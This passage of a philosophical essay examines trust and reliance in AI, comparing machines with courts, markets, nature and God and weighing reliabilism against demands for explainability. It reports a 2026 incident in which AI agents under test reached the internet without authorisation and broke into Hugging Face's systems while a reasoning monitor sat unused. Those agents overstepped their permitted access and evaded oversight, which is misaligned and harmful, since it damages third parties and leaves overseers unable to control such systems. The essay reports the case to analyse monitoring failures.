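Viehoff, then, finds neither version better overall, so long as everyone shares one concept. He answers Ryan's fear that calling machines trustworthy blurs responsibility by citing survey research by Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman. In that research, people who thought AI could be assessed for trustworthiness were no more likely than others to hold it fully morally responsible. Even if the fear has some basis, he thinks the ability to distrust is worth the risk when large companies run technology that is hard to understand and those companies' aims may differ from its users'. Openly distrusting a product may also push its designers to meet a higher standard. He therefore leans towards a moderate position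 like Nickel's. Zanotti and colleagues also seek a middle position in *Keep Trusting*, treating trust in AI and trust between people as distinct notions with a shared core.

### When to stop questioning

The climber cannot tell from any of these definitions whether she ought to stop thinking about her regulator. A simple rule is that a check is worth making when the expected harm it prevents exceeds the burden of checking. Let q be the probability that the regulator will fail on this occasion, d the probability that a check would reveal the fault in time, L the loss from a failure, and c the burden of checking, including the distraction. Under this rule, she should check when q × d × L > c.

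Suppose a climbing club inspects its rope every January. Suppose also, to invent some figures, that a broken rope is 10 million times as bad as the trouble of looking the rope over before a climb, and that a look would reveal half of all dangerous faults. The look is then worth taking unless the chance of failure is below one in five million. Once the climber is on the wall, she can see little of the rope, so d, the share of dangerous faults a look would reveal, is close to zero, and worrying may itself make her slip. She therefore has good reason to question the rope on the ground and forget about it higher up, which is roughly what Nguyen's experienced climber does.

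A climber can learn from the January inspection only what condition the rope was in then. Of two ropes that passed, one may have hung in a cupboard since, while the other has held a dozen hard falls. Nguyen makes a similar point against Sanford Goldberg, who holds that feelings of betrayal towards products are really about the companies that make them. A climber deciding whether to trust an old rope wants to know what has happened to that rope, not what its manufacturer intended. She would learn more from a logbook of falls than from the date on the tag.

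Suppose an app displays a customer's bank balance and moves her spare money into savings accounts, and its maker profits from her inattention because it earns more when she stays in a poor account after the introductory rate expires. She can reasonably stop questioning the balance after a few months, because it has matched her bank statements and she would soon discover a mistake. But she could lose money in a poor savings account for years without noticing, so not having noticed a problem is weak evidence that the app is handling her savings well.

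Here, q may also depend on whether the user is checking. A rope is no more likely to break because the climber has stopped inspecting it, but the app may serve its user worse once she stops looking, since that is when the maker earns most. Its record with customers who check is therefore a poor guide to how well it will serve those who don't. To justify leaving her savings to the app, she would need to know the returns of customers who never check, preferably as reported by someone the maker does not pay. Without that information, distrust in Viehoff's wider sense is the fitting attitude, even if she keeps using the app.

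Chatbots pose a further difficulty because they may answer the same question differently on different days. Boyd (2024), in *Can We Trust AI Chatbots?*, argues that people can stop thinking about an alarm clock because it predictably does only what they set it to do. A chatbot is useful because it gives people information they did not have, so they cannot know beforehand what it will tell them. Boyd concludes that people do not trust chatbots as they trust other machines.

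This confuses not knowing what a source will say with not knowing how reliable it is. People can know that an encyclopedia's articles are usually right without knowing what a particular article says. They need to be able to predict how often a source is wrong, and on which subjects. Variation matters when the answers conflict. If a chatbot gives one date for a battle 70 per cent of the time and a different date otherwise, it is right about that battle at most 70 per cent of the time. Giving the same date every time would not prove it right either, since that date could be wrong.

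Boyd suggests that some people may also trust chatbots because a chatbot has no intention of deceiving them. He mentions a study in which people's belief in conspiracy theories weakened after they talked to one. But a chatbot can be wrong without intending to deceive anyone, and, as Boyd says, it is only as neutral as the material it draws on.

An overall accuracy figure can also mislead. Suppose that a chatbot answers 99 per cent of everyday questions correctly and 60 per cent of obscure ones, and that nine questions in ten are everyday ones. Its overall accuracy is 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.6, or about 95 per cent. A user who stopped checking its answers because of that figure would accept wrong answers to four in ten of her obscure questions. If she can tell the two kinds of question apart, she would do better to check only the answers to obscure ones. She would also have to reassess the chatbot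 when the developer changes the model, because figures for last year's version may not hold for this year's. Ferrario and colleagues suggest that a program that learns can hardly be as trustworthy as one that does not, unless someone sufficiently controls the learning.

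## Trust in institutions, in nature and in God compared with trust in machines

Long before there were chatbots, people depended on courts and currencies, which most of them did not understand and which had no feelings about them. Someone who wins a lawsuit expects the court to enforce the judgment, and someone who sells a car accepts banknotes for it. Neither is confused about what courts and banknotes are. This suggests an argument from parity:

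1. A court or a currency feels nothing.
2. People reasonably trust courts and currencies.
3. Therefore it can be reasonable to trust something that feels nothing.

The argument is valid, and few people would dispute its first premise. If it is sound, machines' lack of feelings does not by itself rule out trusting them. But courts may have some other feature that machines lack.

### Whether trust in a court is trust in its judges

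The most common reply is that institutions consist of people, who can make commitments and respond to those who depend on them. Al holds that a hospital would not be trustworthy if its staff were indifferent to their patients' trust, even if it delivered perfect care. A machine such as a lift contains no people who could respond to its users' trust.

Faulkner (2018), in *Finding Trust in Government*, gives a reason to doubt that officials should respond to trust as friends do. A man waiting for a friend in a café expects his reliance on her to motivate her to come. An official who approved his planning application because he was relying on her would be corrupt. She should judge the application on its details, and her decision should be the same even if he expected a refusal. Al could answer that a good official is moved by the public's dependence on her office, without favouring anyone. Hawley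 could add that the official has committed herself to applying the rules. Both answers are plausible, but they make trust in an official much less personal than trust in a friend.

An institution's commitments may also differ from those of its members. Christian List and Philip Pettit argue in *Group Agency* (2011) that some groups are agents in their own right. Suppose three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. The first thinks the contract was valid and he broke it. The second thinks the contract was valid but he didn't break it, and the third thinks he did what he was accused of but the contract was invalid. If they vote on the verdict, the defendant wins by two to one. If they vote on each issue and let the answers settle the verdict, he loses, because a majority accepts that the contract was valid and a different majority accepts that he broke its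 terms. A court that follows the second procedure can therefore reach a verdict that most of its judges reject. Trusting such a court to stand by its findings is not the same as trusting most of its judges to favour the resulting verdict.

This helps the parity argument, because the court has commitments but no feelings of its own, but it doesn't put machines on a level with courts. List and Pettit use a small robot that sets fallen cylinders upright to introduce the idea of an agent, so they don't require agents to be made of people. But they require more of an agent that bears responsibility, including the ability to judge what is at stake in a choice. The robot lacks this ability, which a court has through its judges.

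Markets look like a better parallel, since nobody intends their results. Giddens (1990), in *The Consequences of Modernity*, says that people trust "money as such", and not mainly the people they deal with. Someone who accepts a banknote assumes that strangers will accept it too. But a government backs the banknote, and the sociologist Georg Simmel linked trust in money to public confidence in that government. No one guarantees the price of wheat in the same way. A farmer who plants wheat because the price is high may be ruined if it collapses, but he has nobody to accuse of betrayal. The parity argument is therefore most convincing for courts, which are made up of people, and least convincing for markets, which are more like machines in this respect.

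### Whether citizens know enough to trust

Russell Hardin would have rejected the second premise. In *Trust and Trustworthiness* (2002), he argues that trust rests on the other person's interest in keeping the relationship going, which he calls "encapsulated interest". Faulkner reports that Hardin concluded that most citizens of large modern societies cannot trust their governments. A taxpayer, for example, has never met the inspector who handles her return and does not know whether he cares about keeping her goodwill.

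Faulkner replies that people have other grounds for predicting what officials will do. For example, the inspector may fear being disciplined or may think well of cooperation. Pettit, whom Faulkner also discusses, adds that no set of rules can remove an official's discretion, so citizens have to form some view of the officials as well as the rules. Möllering (2013), in *Trust without knowledge?*, accepts that trust in government may be overrated but thinks Hardin overstates his case in calling it impossible or unnecessary. Hardin (2013), in *Government without trust*, is not alarmed by the decline of trust in government and suggests that people may need it less as governments play a smaller part in the economy.

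If Hardin is right, the parity argument does not work for trust, but a similar argument still works for reliance. People reasonably rely on tax offices without knowing the officials' motives, because they know roughly how often returns go wrong and what they can do about it. Not knowing what goes on inside a system is therefore not always a good reason to avoid it.

### Confidence and trust

The sociologist Niklas Luhmann would call most of this confidence rather than trust. In *Familiarity, Confidence, Trust* (2000), he says that people have confidence when they do not consider any alternative, as when they leave home each morning without a weapon. They trust when they choose to take a risk they could have avoided, such as buying a used car or leaving a new babysitter alone in the flat. A buyer whose car breaks down may regret her own decision, but if a stranger attacks her in the street,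 she will blame him and not her failure to carry a gun. Luhmann adds that trust is needed only when the possible harm outweighs the benefit, since otherwise people can calculate that the risk is acceptable.

The same institution can require both confidence and trust. Anyone who takes part in an economy must have confidence in money, but saving it or choosing an investment also takes trust. Elections can turn confidence in politicians into trust, at least for voters whose party wins. That trust can turn back into confidence if people come to believe that voting makes no difference.

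Giddens thinks Luhmann makes trust too deliberate. He argues that trust is usually a continuous state and that people who do nothing may also be running a risk. He treats trust as one type of confidence, whereas The Hedgehog Review (2001) reserves the term for dealings with people whose behaviour one cannot predict because there is neither a system of sanctions nor enough familiarity.

Whatever we call people's reliance on a system, it matters whether they can refuse it. Suppose a patient can choose whether a radiologist or an AI system reads her scan. If she chooses the system, she trusts it in Luhmann's sense, and might regret doing so. If every hospital then adopts the system, she no longer has a choice to regret. The system is now harder to avoid but no more accurate, so its universal use is weak evidence that people should rely on it.

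### The people at the counter

Giddens explains how people can live with "abstract systems", his term for money and bodies of technical expertise, without understanding them. When he goes upstairs at home, he knows the house could in principle collapse but knows little about how architects and builders prevent this. His faith is less in them than in the knowledge they apply. This faith has some basis, because such systems usually work and regulators license machines and oversee aircraft manufacturers. But people also rely on these systems because they learn to respect science at school, before they learn how often scientists disagree, and because they have few alternatives. Someone who dislikes fluoride can drink bottled water but would find it hard to give up piped water altogether.

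People mostly meet abstract systems through their representatives, such as doctors and cabin crew, at what Giddens calls "access points". He suggests that a crew's calm cheerfulness probably reassures passengers as much as any announcement of safety statistics. But passengers can learn almost nothing about the engines from the crew's manner. Professionals also do much of their work out of sight, and Giddens thinks patients would trust medical staff less if they knew about all the mistakes made on the wards.

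The security expert Bruce Schneier worries about what happens when an institution's representative is a machine. His *AI and Trust* (2023) distinguishes interpersonal trust, which rests on a person's morals and reputation, from social trust, which rests on laws and security technology. Someone relies on interpersonal trust when she asks a friend to take a parcel across town, and on social trust when she posts it. Social trust allows far more people to cooperate, though Schneier notes that the rules it depends on can embed prejudice and leave little room for context.

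Schneier predicts that people will mistake AI systems for friends because they talk like people, and that profit-seeking companies will exploit the mistake. For example, a chatbot might recommend a hotel because the hotel paid the chatbot's developer. The comparison with Giddens's cabin crew supports part of this prediction. A steward who seems calm may know that nothing is wrong, and he shares the passengers' risk. A chatbot's confident tone is part of the product, and the chatbot may sound just as confident when its answer is false.

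### How a court differs from a machine

Incentives and sanctions can influence the people in institutions, but not machines. Appiah (2017), in *Trust and Entrustment*, points out that rewards and punishments can make it reasonable to entrust something to a person one does not trust, as long as one can tell whether that person has complied. Officials, for example, can lose their jobs or go to prison. A fine has no effect on a lift, although it may persuade the owner to have the cables inspected. On the other hand, nobody can bribe or frighten a sentencing program as they might a judge, though they could bribe whoever controls it.

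Checking on people can also damage the relationship or make them behave worse, and neither is a risk when inspecting a machine such as a lift. Faulkner imagines a shopkeeper who trusts a friend with the till but turns on the security camera. The friend would take this as a sign of distrust. Faulkner also cites a study by John Braithwaite and Toni Makkai of Australian nursing homes, in which new quality standards undermined the care they were meant to secure. Faulkner suggests that people who are treated as knaves are more likely to act like them.

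Schneier notes that borrowers once needed a personal relationship with a banker, whereas now algorithms decide who gets a loan and borrowers have more lenders to choose from. A reader replied on his blog that this is little comfort to an applicant the algorithm turns down, because she has nobody to appeal to. In court, she could appeal to different judges with the power to overturn the first decision, whereas running the same program on the same data would usually repeat the refusal. But a bank could let her appeal to a loan officer, so the lack of an appeal is a fault in how the bank uses the program. Institutions can also obstruct appeals themselves, and the British Post Office made it harder for its own branch managers to challenge its accounting software by vouching for it.

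Once someone has found an error, software is often easier to correct than an institution. A developer can send a repair to every copy overnight, while a new legal rule has to reach thousands of judges, some of whom will misread it. But a repair can also contain a new error, which then spreads to every copy just as quickly.

Consistency has a similar drawback. Two judges may treat identical cases differently, which is unfair, but their disagreement can reveal that one of them is wrong. Suppose each of five lenders wrongly rejects one sound applicant in ten. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all five reject the same sound applicant is 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. If all five use the same scoring program, the chance is one in ten. Each lender is as accurate as before, but 10,000 times as many sound applicants cannot borrow from any of the five. In *Modernity and Self-Identity*,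 Giddens warns that greater interdependence makes people more vulnerable to events that affect a whole system. Institutions face this danger too, as when a bank run spreads, but identical copies of a program have the same faults from the start.

Neither courts nor machines are easy to inspect. Judges publish reasons, which lawyers can criticise, but those may not be the real reasons for their decisions. Nobody can test judges by giving them the same case twice, because they would remember it. A program may give no reasons, but an auditor can run it on 10,000 invented loan applications, then change only the applicants' postcodes and see which answers change.

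Feelings play little part in these comparisons, except where people resent being watched. Much of what protects people from a bad court could also protect them from a bad machine, if someone provides it. For example, a machine's owner can be punished even though the machine cannot. A person or another system can also reconsider an unusual case on appeal, but only if someone has given them the authority to do so.

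### Relying on the machine and trusting its makers

Since people have to supply these protections, a natural view is that we rely on the machine and trust the people behind it. Al recommends this view because developers, unlike their products, can respond to trust and blame. Schneier similarly wants governments to regulate the companies that control AI, and to give those companies duties like the ones doctors owe patients and lawyers owe clients. In *On the Relationship Between Interpersonal Trust and Technological Reliability* (2025), Caltagirone, Conover and colleagues propose that trust applies to the whole network of people and information around a system, and to the artefact only by analogy.

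This view explains where complaints should go, but it helps less when each engineer knows only a small part of the system, because a user can then hardly trust any one of them to have got it right. List and Pettit's account addresses this problem, because a company can make a commitment that no employee could fulfil alone. Schneier says he trusts the airline to put a well-trained, well-rested pilot in the cockpit more than he trusts the particular pilot. Similarly, a developer can commit to testing a system, monitoring it and withdrawing it if necessary.

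Such a commitment is worth little if the company fails to put together what its staff know. A blog post by Changkun, drawing on reports by OpenAI and the independent evaluator METR, describes a case from 2026. In late May, an OpenAI team noticed an AI agent using a message board and reaching the internet when it should not have. On 27 June, staff traced suspicious network activity to a test of such agents, but on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. In early July, the company took a compromised server offline, but its incident-response leaders did not realise what the message board meant. The tests resumed on 7 July. Between 11 and 13 July, agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

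OpenAI had software that could read the agents' written reasoning, but nobody was running it on these tests. When staff ran it afterwards, it was very effective at flagging the activity. Several people had seen part of the problem and the rest was on record, but the company did not act in time. Even if Hugging Face had correctly believed that OpenAI meant no harm, that would have been a poor reason to feel safe.

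Even a well-run, honest company can assure users only of what it knows. If the developers do not know how their system will behave in unfamiliar conditions, users can trust them to admit it, but cannot learn from them that it will behave well. Outside auditors may know more, but as Changkun notes, the sociologist Susan Shapiro observed in 1987 that those who guard against abuses of trust need guardians of their own.

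Hardin's account also raises the question of whether the maker has an interest in looking after the user. Losing one customer could ruin a small firm that makes pacemakers for a few hospitals. A company with 100 million subscribers will hardly notice if one leaves, so its interest in serving her well depends on whether many others would also notice a fault and go elsewhere. Regulators can strengthen that interest by fining the company for faults that customers would miss.

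### Trust in God

The clearest contrast with all this is the believer's trust in a God whose goodwill is assured. In *Deep atheism and AI risk*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes what it would be like to trust such a God, though he does not believe in one. He explains that if a perfect God were the source of everything, then everything real would be good in some way, even if people could not see how. Believers would still have to act, but they could relax, knowing that all would ultimately be well.

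This sort of trust can survive a disaster. Carlsmith quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, whose brother died at nineteen. Their religious family had to understand the death as the act of a benevolent God, while Yudkowsky thought he already knew what kind of universe he lived in. Believers may also doubt God's character. After his wife's death, C. S. Lewis feared that God might exist and be evil. But someone who is sure of God's goodness has grounds to think there is a reason for what happened, even if she doesn't know what it is. A driver whose brakes fail has no comparable grounds to think the failure was for the best, and should conclude that something is wrong with the brakes.

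The philosopher Lara Buchak gives a more general account of faith, which does not require assured goodwill, in *Can It Be Rational to Have Faith?* (2012). On her view, someone who has faith in a claim takes a risk on its being true and prefers to commit without first looking for more evidence. For example, a husband with faith in his wife's fidelity does not hire a detective before deciding to stay with her.

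On the standard theory of rational choice, looking at free evidence never makes a decision worse in expectation, because one can always ignore it. Buchak's theory also allows cautious people to give extra weight to bad outcomes. Suppose a husband values staying with his wife at 10 if she is faithful and 0 if she is not, and values leaving at 5 either way. He is 95 per cent sure that she is faithful. There is a five in six chance that a detective's report would make him certain of it, and otherwise the report would lower his confidence to 70 per cent.

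Suppose also that he is cautious and therefore squares the probability of doing better than the worst outcome. Staying without a report is then worth 10 × 0.95², or about 9.0. After a discouraging report, staying would be worth only 10 × 0.7², or 4.9, so he would leave, even though his wife would probably be faithful. Hiring the detective guarantees him at least 5 and gives him a five-in-six chance of 5 more, which is worth 5 + 5 × (5/6)², or about 8.5. He therefore does better not to hire the detective.

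The result holds only if the evidence is inconclusive. Suppose the same numbers describe a passenger deciding whether to take a lift, and a free inspection would show for certain whether the cable is sound. Inspecting first is worth 5 + 5 × 0.95², or about 9.5, which is better than boarding straight away. Buchak therefore defends faith only where someone is already confident and the evidence she could obtain would not settle the matter against her. Engineers can often devise a test that would settle it. Where they can't, and the available tests are misleading as well as weak, Buchak's argument could in principle apply to a machine. Even then, it would justify only someone risking her own safety, and not a lift company that failed to inspect the cables for its passengers.

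### Trust in nature

People also depend on nature, although it makes no promises and has no maker they can sue. A farmer sows because the field bore grain in earlier years. Simmel called this kind of expectation "weak inductive knowledge", and Frederiksen lists it as the first of Simmel's three foundations of trust. Luhmann argues in *Trust and Power*, much as Nguyen does, that people have to take some things for granted, including the ordinary nature of the world. But the farmer's reason to expect another harvest comes from the earlier ones.

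Carlsmith discusses a more ambitious trust, the feeling that nature is on our side. He contrasts it with what he calls "deep atheism", a fundamental mistrust of nature that he finds in Yudkowsky. One of his examples is Timothy Treadwell, who tried to live gently among bears and was eaten by one. The film-maker Werner Herzog accused Treadwell of ignoring nature's "overwhelming indifference".

One argument for this mistrust is that there are far more ways for things to be indifferent to human purposes than to serve them. If you shake a box of sand, you should not expect a sandcastle. Without a God to connect what exists with what is good, people would need evidence before supposing that any part of nature was good for them. Carlsmith admits that this argument is not rigorous, since if we only want the sand not to suffer, we can expect to get what we want. He adds that evidence is plentiful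 and soon matters more than the starting assumption. It may show someone that she can trust her parents, some institutions and many natural processes.

He adds that vigilance takes effort. It makes little sense for a child to recheck everything her parents tell her is safe unless she expects to do better than they did. It also makes little sense for a passenger who knows nothing about lifts to check one that a competent inspector has already examined.

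In one respect, the passenger has a better reason for optimism than Treadwell had, because engineers chose the parts of the lift to carry people safely, whereas bears did not evolve to be good company for humans. The farmer is better off than someone who uses new software in that he can draw on thousands of years of harvests, and the laws of physics don't change overnight as software can.

The makers' intentions are weaker evidence about an AI system that learns from data than about a lift. Engineers specify the lift's cables and brakes, but the developers of a trained system choose its training, which produces much that they did not choose. Carlsmith describes Yudkowsky's fear that training may give a system goals nobody intended, and that making it more intelligent would not correct them. Even if that fear is mistaken, a user who knows only what the developers intended still has to find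 out what the training produced.

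## Whether reliability is enough when nobody understands the system

The user of a trained system can try to look inside it or count how often it is right. She rarely learns much by looking inside. In *AI, reliability and trust* (2025), an episode of ABC's Philosopher's Zone, the philosopher Sam Baron explains that developers know how a large neural network is laid out and how to train it, but not how information passes through its billions of connections to produce a particular answer. He compares the network to the brain, which neuroscientists cannot follow step by step either. Everyone depends on a brain, so perhaps people can reasonably depend on other things they do not understand.

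### Beliefs that nobody can prove from scratch

Someone who remembers locking her front door does not know how her brain stored the event. If asked why she trusts her memory, she will probably say that it has been reliable, but she has to rely on her memory to say that.

In 1748, David Hume raised a similar problem about learning from experience. Bread has always nourished us, so we expect the next loaf to nourish us too. Logic does not guarantee this, because we can suppose without contradiction that the next loaf will not nourish us. Such expectations have usually turned out right, but their past success is evidence about the next loaf only if we already assume that the future will resemble the past.

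The philosopher William Alston called this kind of problem epistemic circularity. Suppose someone tests her eyesight by keeping a list of what she seemed to see and what was actually there. On Monday, for example, she seemed to see a cup on the table, and there was a cup. After 1,000 entries without a mistake, she concludes that her eyesight is excellent. None of her premises is that her eyesight is reliable, so the argument is not circular in the usual sense, but she used her eyes to fill in both halves of every entry. A fortune-teller could show in the same way that her crystal ball is never wrong, as long as she checks each vision by looking into the ball again. Alston thought that every attempt to prove perception reliable eventually uses perception. He still considered it reasonable to go on using our eyes, since we have nothing better.

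### Goldman's reliabilism and Mr Truetemp

Alvin Goldman proposed in *What Is Justified Belief?* (1979) that nobody needs such a proof. On his view, called reliabilism, a belief is justified if the process that produced it mostly leads to true beliefs. Memory and good eyesight qualify, but wishful thinking does not. If Jones thinks he has just seen a mountain goat, a good look from thirty yards away justifies his belief better than a glimpse of something on a distant ridge, even if he doesn't know how vision works.

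Goldman added a condition to deal with people who ignore evidence. Roughly, a person's belief is not justified if she could have used another reliable way of thinking that would have led her to give it up.

A well-known objection to reliabilism is Keith Lehrer's 1990 story of Mr Truetemp. A surgeon secretly implants a device in Truetemp's head that measures the temperature and causes him to have thoughts about it. These thoughts are nearly always right, but he has no idea why he has them and has never checked one. When he thinks that it is 104 degrees Fahrenheit, and it is, Lehrer held that he does not know that it is 104 degrees. Many people would add that he is not justified in believing it.

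A reliabilist can appeal to Goldman's extra condition. Truetemp could have reflected that people cannot normally sense the temperature to the exact degree, and this would have made him doubt the thought. This reply may save the theory, but a reliabilist who gives it concedes that Truetemp should have wanted evidence.

Suppose Truetemp hangs a thermometer on the wall and finds that it agrees with his hunches about the temperature all summer. He still knows nothing about the implant that produces them, but he now has a good reason to believe the next one. If instead the surgeon explained the device's circuits to him but admitted that she had never tested it, he would understand where his hunches come from, yet he would be wise to check the thermometer before believing one. Truetemp lacked evidence of his own accuracy, and understanding the device would help him only to the extent that it provided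 such evidence.

### Checking a machine from outside

A machine such as the thermometer on the wall is easier to vouch for than human perception. Nobody can check perception as a whole without perceiving something, but an engineer can check one thermometer against another or put it in melting ice. A thoroughgoing sceptic may object that she has to use her eyes to read it, but that objection would apply just as much to a machine whose workings she understood completely.

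A check on a system's reliability has to be independent of the system. Suppose a company trains a program to grade essays and then measures its accuracy with a second program trained on the same marked essays. If the markers overrated long essays, both programs may do so too, and their agreement would not show that the grades are accurate.

In some uses, nobody can compare the system's prediction with the outcome. If a program predicts that a prisoner will reoffend and the parole board keeps him in prison, the board will never learn whether the program was right about him. It could learn something from similar prisoners whom it released, but only by assuming that they really were similar. *When Is Explainable AI Useful?* (Robbins 2025) distinguishes outputs that people can verify from those they cannot.

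Even when people can check a machine, they need a reason to believe it is reliable between checks. Physicists know why mercury rises in a tube, which gives them a reason to rely on the instrument. A patient who knows nothing about medicine can ask where her surgeon trained. Duede argues that scientists rely on instruments and experts on different grounds, and that belief in the reliability of deep learning can't be reduced to either. He does not deny that such belief can be justified.

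### Computational reliabilism

Juan Durán and Nico Formanek offered an account of that justification in 2018, in a paper about computer simulations. A simulation of a galaxy may involve so many calculations that no human being could follow them all. Durán and Formanek adapted Goldman's definition to such cases: someone is justified in believing a result if a reliable simulation produced it. They then asked what could show that a simulation is reliable, and named four sources of evidence:

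- Verification and validation: the program solves its equations correctly, and its results match measurements.
- Robustness: the results do not change much when researchers vary assumptions that should make little difference.
- History: earlier uses of the same methods succeeded or failed.
- Expert knowledge: people who know the subject can judge the model and its results.

Durán has since extended the view, known as computational reliabilism, to AI. In Durán and Pozzi's summary, the indicators now fall under technical robustness, fit with computer-based scientific practice, and the social process by which scientists come to accept a belief. The main rival to computational reliabilism is transparency, the view that people should form beliefs about an algorithm's outputs by uncovering its workings.

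Unless Goldman's extra condition excluded them, his original theory would justify Truetemp's hunches even if no one had ever checked them. Computational reliabilism gives users indicators of reliability that they can cite, but these are only signs and can all mislead at once. A bridge simulation may have been right about every bridge so far because all of them were short. Its results might also stay stable when engineers vary the assumptions, and experts might approve of it because of its record. All this evidence could be irrelevant to the first long bridge.

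### Which success rate counts

The long bridge is an example of the generality problem. Any process belongs to many types, and each type has its own success rate. Goldman himself noticed this problem, and Earl Conee and Richard Feldman raised it as an objection to reliabilism in 1998.

Suppose a program that looks for pneumonia in chest X-rays has classified 10,000 scans, 94 per cent of them correctly. It was right about 97 per cent of the scans of patients under 40 and 82 per cent of the scans from portable machines. Only 30 scans fall into both groups, and the program classified 27 of them, or 90 per cent, correctly. A doctor now has a portable scan of a patient aged 35. The program's result for this scan belongs to all four types, and each figure is correct for its type. She could also narrow the type until it contained only this scan, but the success rate would then be either zero or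 100 per cent, and she would need to know whether the patient has pneumonia to find out which.

Conee and Feldman argued that reliabilists have no principled way of choosing the type. Doctors still have to choose one, and a narrower type is usually more relevant but leaves fewer cases to learn from. Knowledge of the subject helps them choose. Hospitals tend to use portable machines for patients who are too ill to move, and the pictures are often less clear, so this doctor has good reason to worry about the 82 per cent. She needs to understand X-rays and patients to know this, but she doesn't need to understand the program.

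Sometimes, though, people need to know what a program has learned. In the 1990s, researchers trained several systems to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate, according to a 2015 account by Rich Caruana and colleagues. But another system, whose rules people could read, had learned from the same data that asthma lowers the risk of death. Asthmatic patients in those records did die less often, because doctors had sent them straight to intensive care. The researchers feared that the neural network had picked up the same pattern, so they did not use it on patients.

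The network's accuracy figures were correct for patients whose doctors treated them as before. If hospitals had used its predictions to decide whom to send home, they would have changed the treatment that made the predictions accurate. The researchers found this danger by reading the rules, before anyone was hurt. A trial might also have revealed it, but some asthmatic patients might have died in the trial.

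### Baron, Fan and Robertson

Whether people must be able to explain an AI system before they can properly trust it became the subject of an exchange in the journal *Philosophy & Technology* in 2025. Drawing on Baron's *Trust, Explainability and AI* (2025) and his radio interview, we can set out his argument as follows:

1. Some kinds of trust require an explanation of why the trustee acts as it does, because they involve expecting goodwill or moral commitment.
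2. People should not trust AI in these ways, because present systems have no minds.
3. The kinds of trust that do suit AI, such as relying on it without constantly questioning it, require only good evidence that it works.
4. Its outputs alone can provide that evidence.
5. Therefore, explainability is not necessary for the kinds of trust in AI that matter.

Baron imagines finding an alien object in a field that is very good at suggesting recipes one likes. Once enough of its recipes had been good, he thinks, it would be fine to rely on the object, even if nobody could explain, even in principle, how it works. He says the same of medical AI, since researchers can compare its diagnoses with the diseases patients turn out to have, and can do so separately for patients in Australia, America and Europe. An explanation would make it easier to rely on the system but is not strictly required.

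Ning Fan replied in *Explainability Is Necessary for AI's Trustworthiness*. According to Robertson's *AI, Trust and Reliability* (2025), Fan holds that these systems are not appropriate objects of trust because they are opaque. This conflicts with Baron's third step, on which good evidence that a system works is enough. Robertson disputes that opacity rules out trust and judges Baron's case stronger than Fan allows.

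Opacity does not always disqualify something, since people sensibly depend on many things they cannot fully explain. *Justifiability and AI* gives the example of paracetamol, which doctors have recommended for decades although nobody fully understands how it relieves pain. Human experts are partly opaque too. The philosopher Inkeri Koskinen argues that scientists cannot take proper responsibility for the workings of opaque AI, but Peters accuses her of overlooking similarities between human and AI opacity. An experienced radiologist may spot a tumour without being able to say how, and her colleagues judge her partly by how often she has been right.

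Paracetamol also shows how a partial explanation can help. Researchers know a good deal about how an overdose destroys the liver. The body turns some of the drug into a poison and runs out of the substance that neutralises it. This knowledge led them to an antidote. Trials of ordinary doses showed that the drug was useful, but doctors could not have learned from them how to treat an overdose.

Baron claims, in Robertson's summary, that trust can be appropriate given a sound inductive basis. Fan's side has a better argument if it focuses on the word "sound", because a long record does not always provide a sound basis. Suppose the alien object has suggested 500 good dinners, all made with supermarket ingredients, and then recommends a mushroom growing in the woods. The earlier dinners show that it matches people's tastes, but not that it avoids poison, because the supermarket's ingredients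 were already safe. Its owner needs to know whether it screens for poison. She could find out from an explanation, but also from a laboratory test of the mushroom or a book on fungi. This supports Baron's view that explanation is one source of evidence among several. It also means that the number of past successes alone does not establish whether the evidence is good enough.

The explanations available for AI may be poor evidence in any case. *Justifiability and AI* points out that many explanation methods build a separate, simpler model to rationalise a particular prediction, which reveals little about how the original system works. *How can we trust opaque systems?* (2025) proposes testing whether each method is robust and whether different methods give the same explanation in comparable cases. The paper cites studies in which explanations failed one test or the other, but leaves open how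 strongly passing both is associated with correct results. A hospital that bought a system because it came with explanations might therefore be no safer than one that looked only at its error rate.

People also want explanations for reasons unrelated to accuracy. In one of Baron's examples, the Australian welfare agency, Centrelink, tells a woman that she owes it a large sum. If officials can say only that an AI system worked it out, she has no way to challenge the debt. Even if the system were right 99 per cent of the time, that would not help her show that it was wrong in her case. Baron adds that a society might be morally healthier if it used only systems it understood, though it would be less efficient. Neither point conflicts with his conclusion, which is about whether trust requires explanations, not whether people are entitled to them.

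### Telling users how reliable a system is

John Dorsch and Ophelia Deroy go further than Baron in *Quasi-Metacognitive Machines* (2024). They argue that developers should not try to make AI morally trustworthy, because this would encourage people to trust something that cannot deserve it. They think people need to rely on a system to the right degree, and that communicating how reliable it is is enough for that. They compare such communication to people's ability to judge the quality of their own information, as when a witness says she is fairly sure but did not see the man's face. They cite experiments in which users relied on AI more appropriately after researchers showed them a score for its reliability.

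The F1 score combines precision (the share of a system's alarms that are correct) with recall (the share of real cases it catches). If P is precision and R is recall, F1 = 2PR/(P + R).

Systems with the same score can be dangerous in different ways. Suppose that 160 patients in a hospital have a tumour. One program flags 100 patients, 80 of them correctly, so its precision is 0.8 and its recall 0.5. Another flags 256 patients, 128 of them correctly, so its precision is 0.5 and its recall 0.8. Both have an F1 score of about 0.62, but a doctor would want to know which one she was using, because the first misses 80 tumours, while the second misses 32 but raises 108 more false alarms.

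She would also like a figure for the patient in front of her. Weather forecasters have long attached such figures to individual forecasts. When they give a 70 per cent chance of rain, it should rain on about 70 per cent of those occasions. A walker can decide whether to take a coat without knowing any meteorology, as long as someone has checked that the percentages are right.

### An opaque model and the weather

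Weather forecasting is now also one of the best fields for observing how an opaque system performs. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs two systems side by side. Its Integrated Forecasting System (IFS) calculates the weather from physical equations, while its Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS) learned to forecast from records of past weather. According to *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025), the first version of the AIFS, which issues a single forecast, has been fully operational since 25 February 2025. A second version, live since 1 July 2025, produces an ensemble of 51 slightly different forecasts to show how uncertain the outlook is. Both versions run four times a day and forecast up to 15 days ahead, so anyone can compare each forecast with the actual weather within about two weeks.

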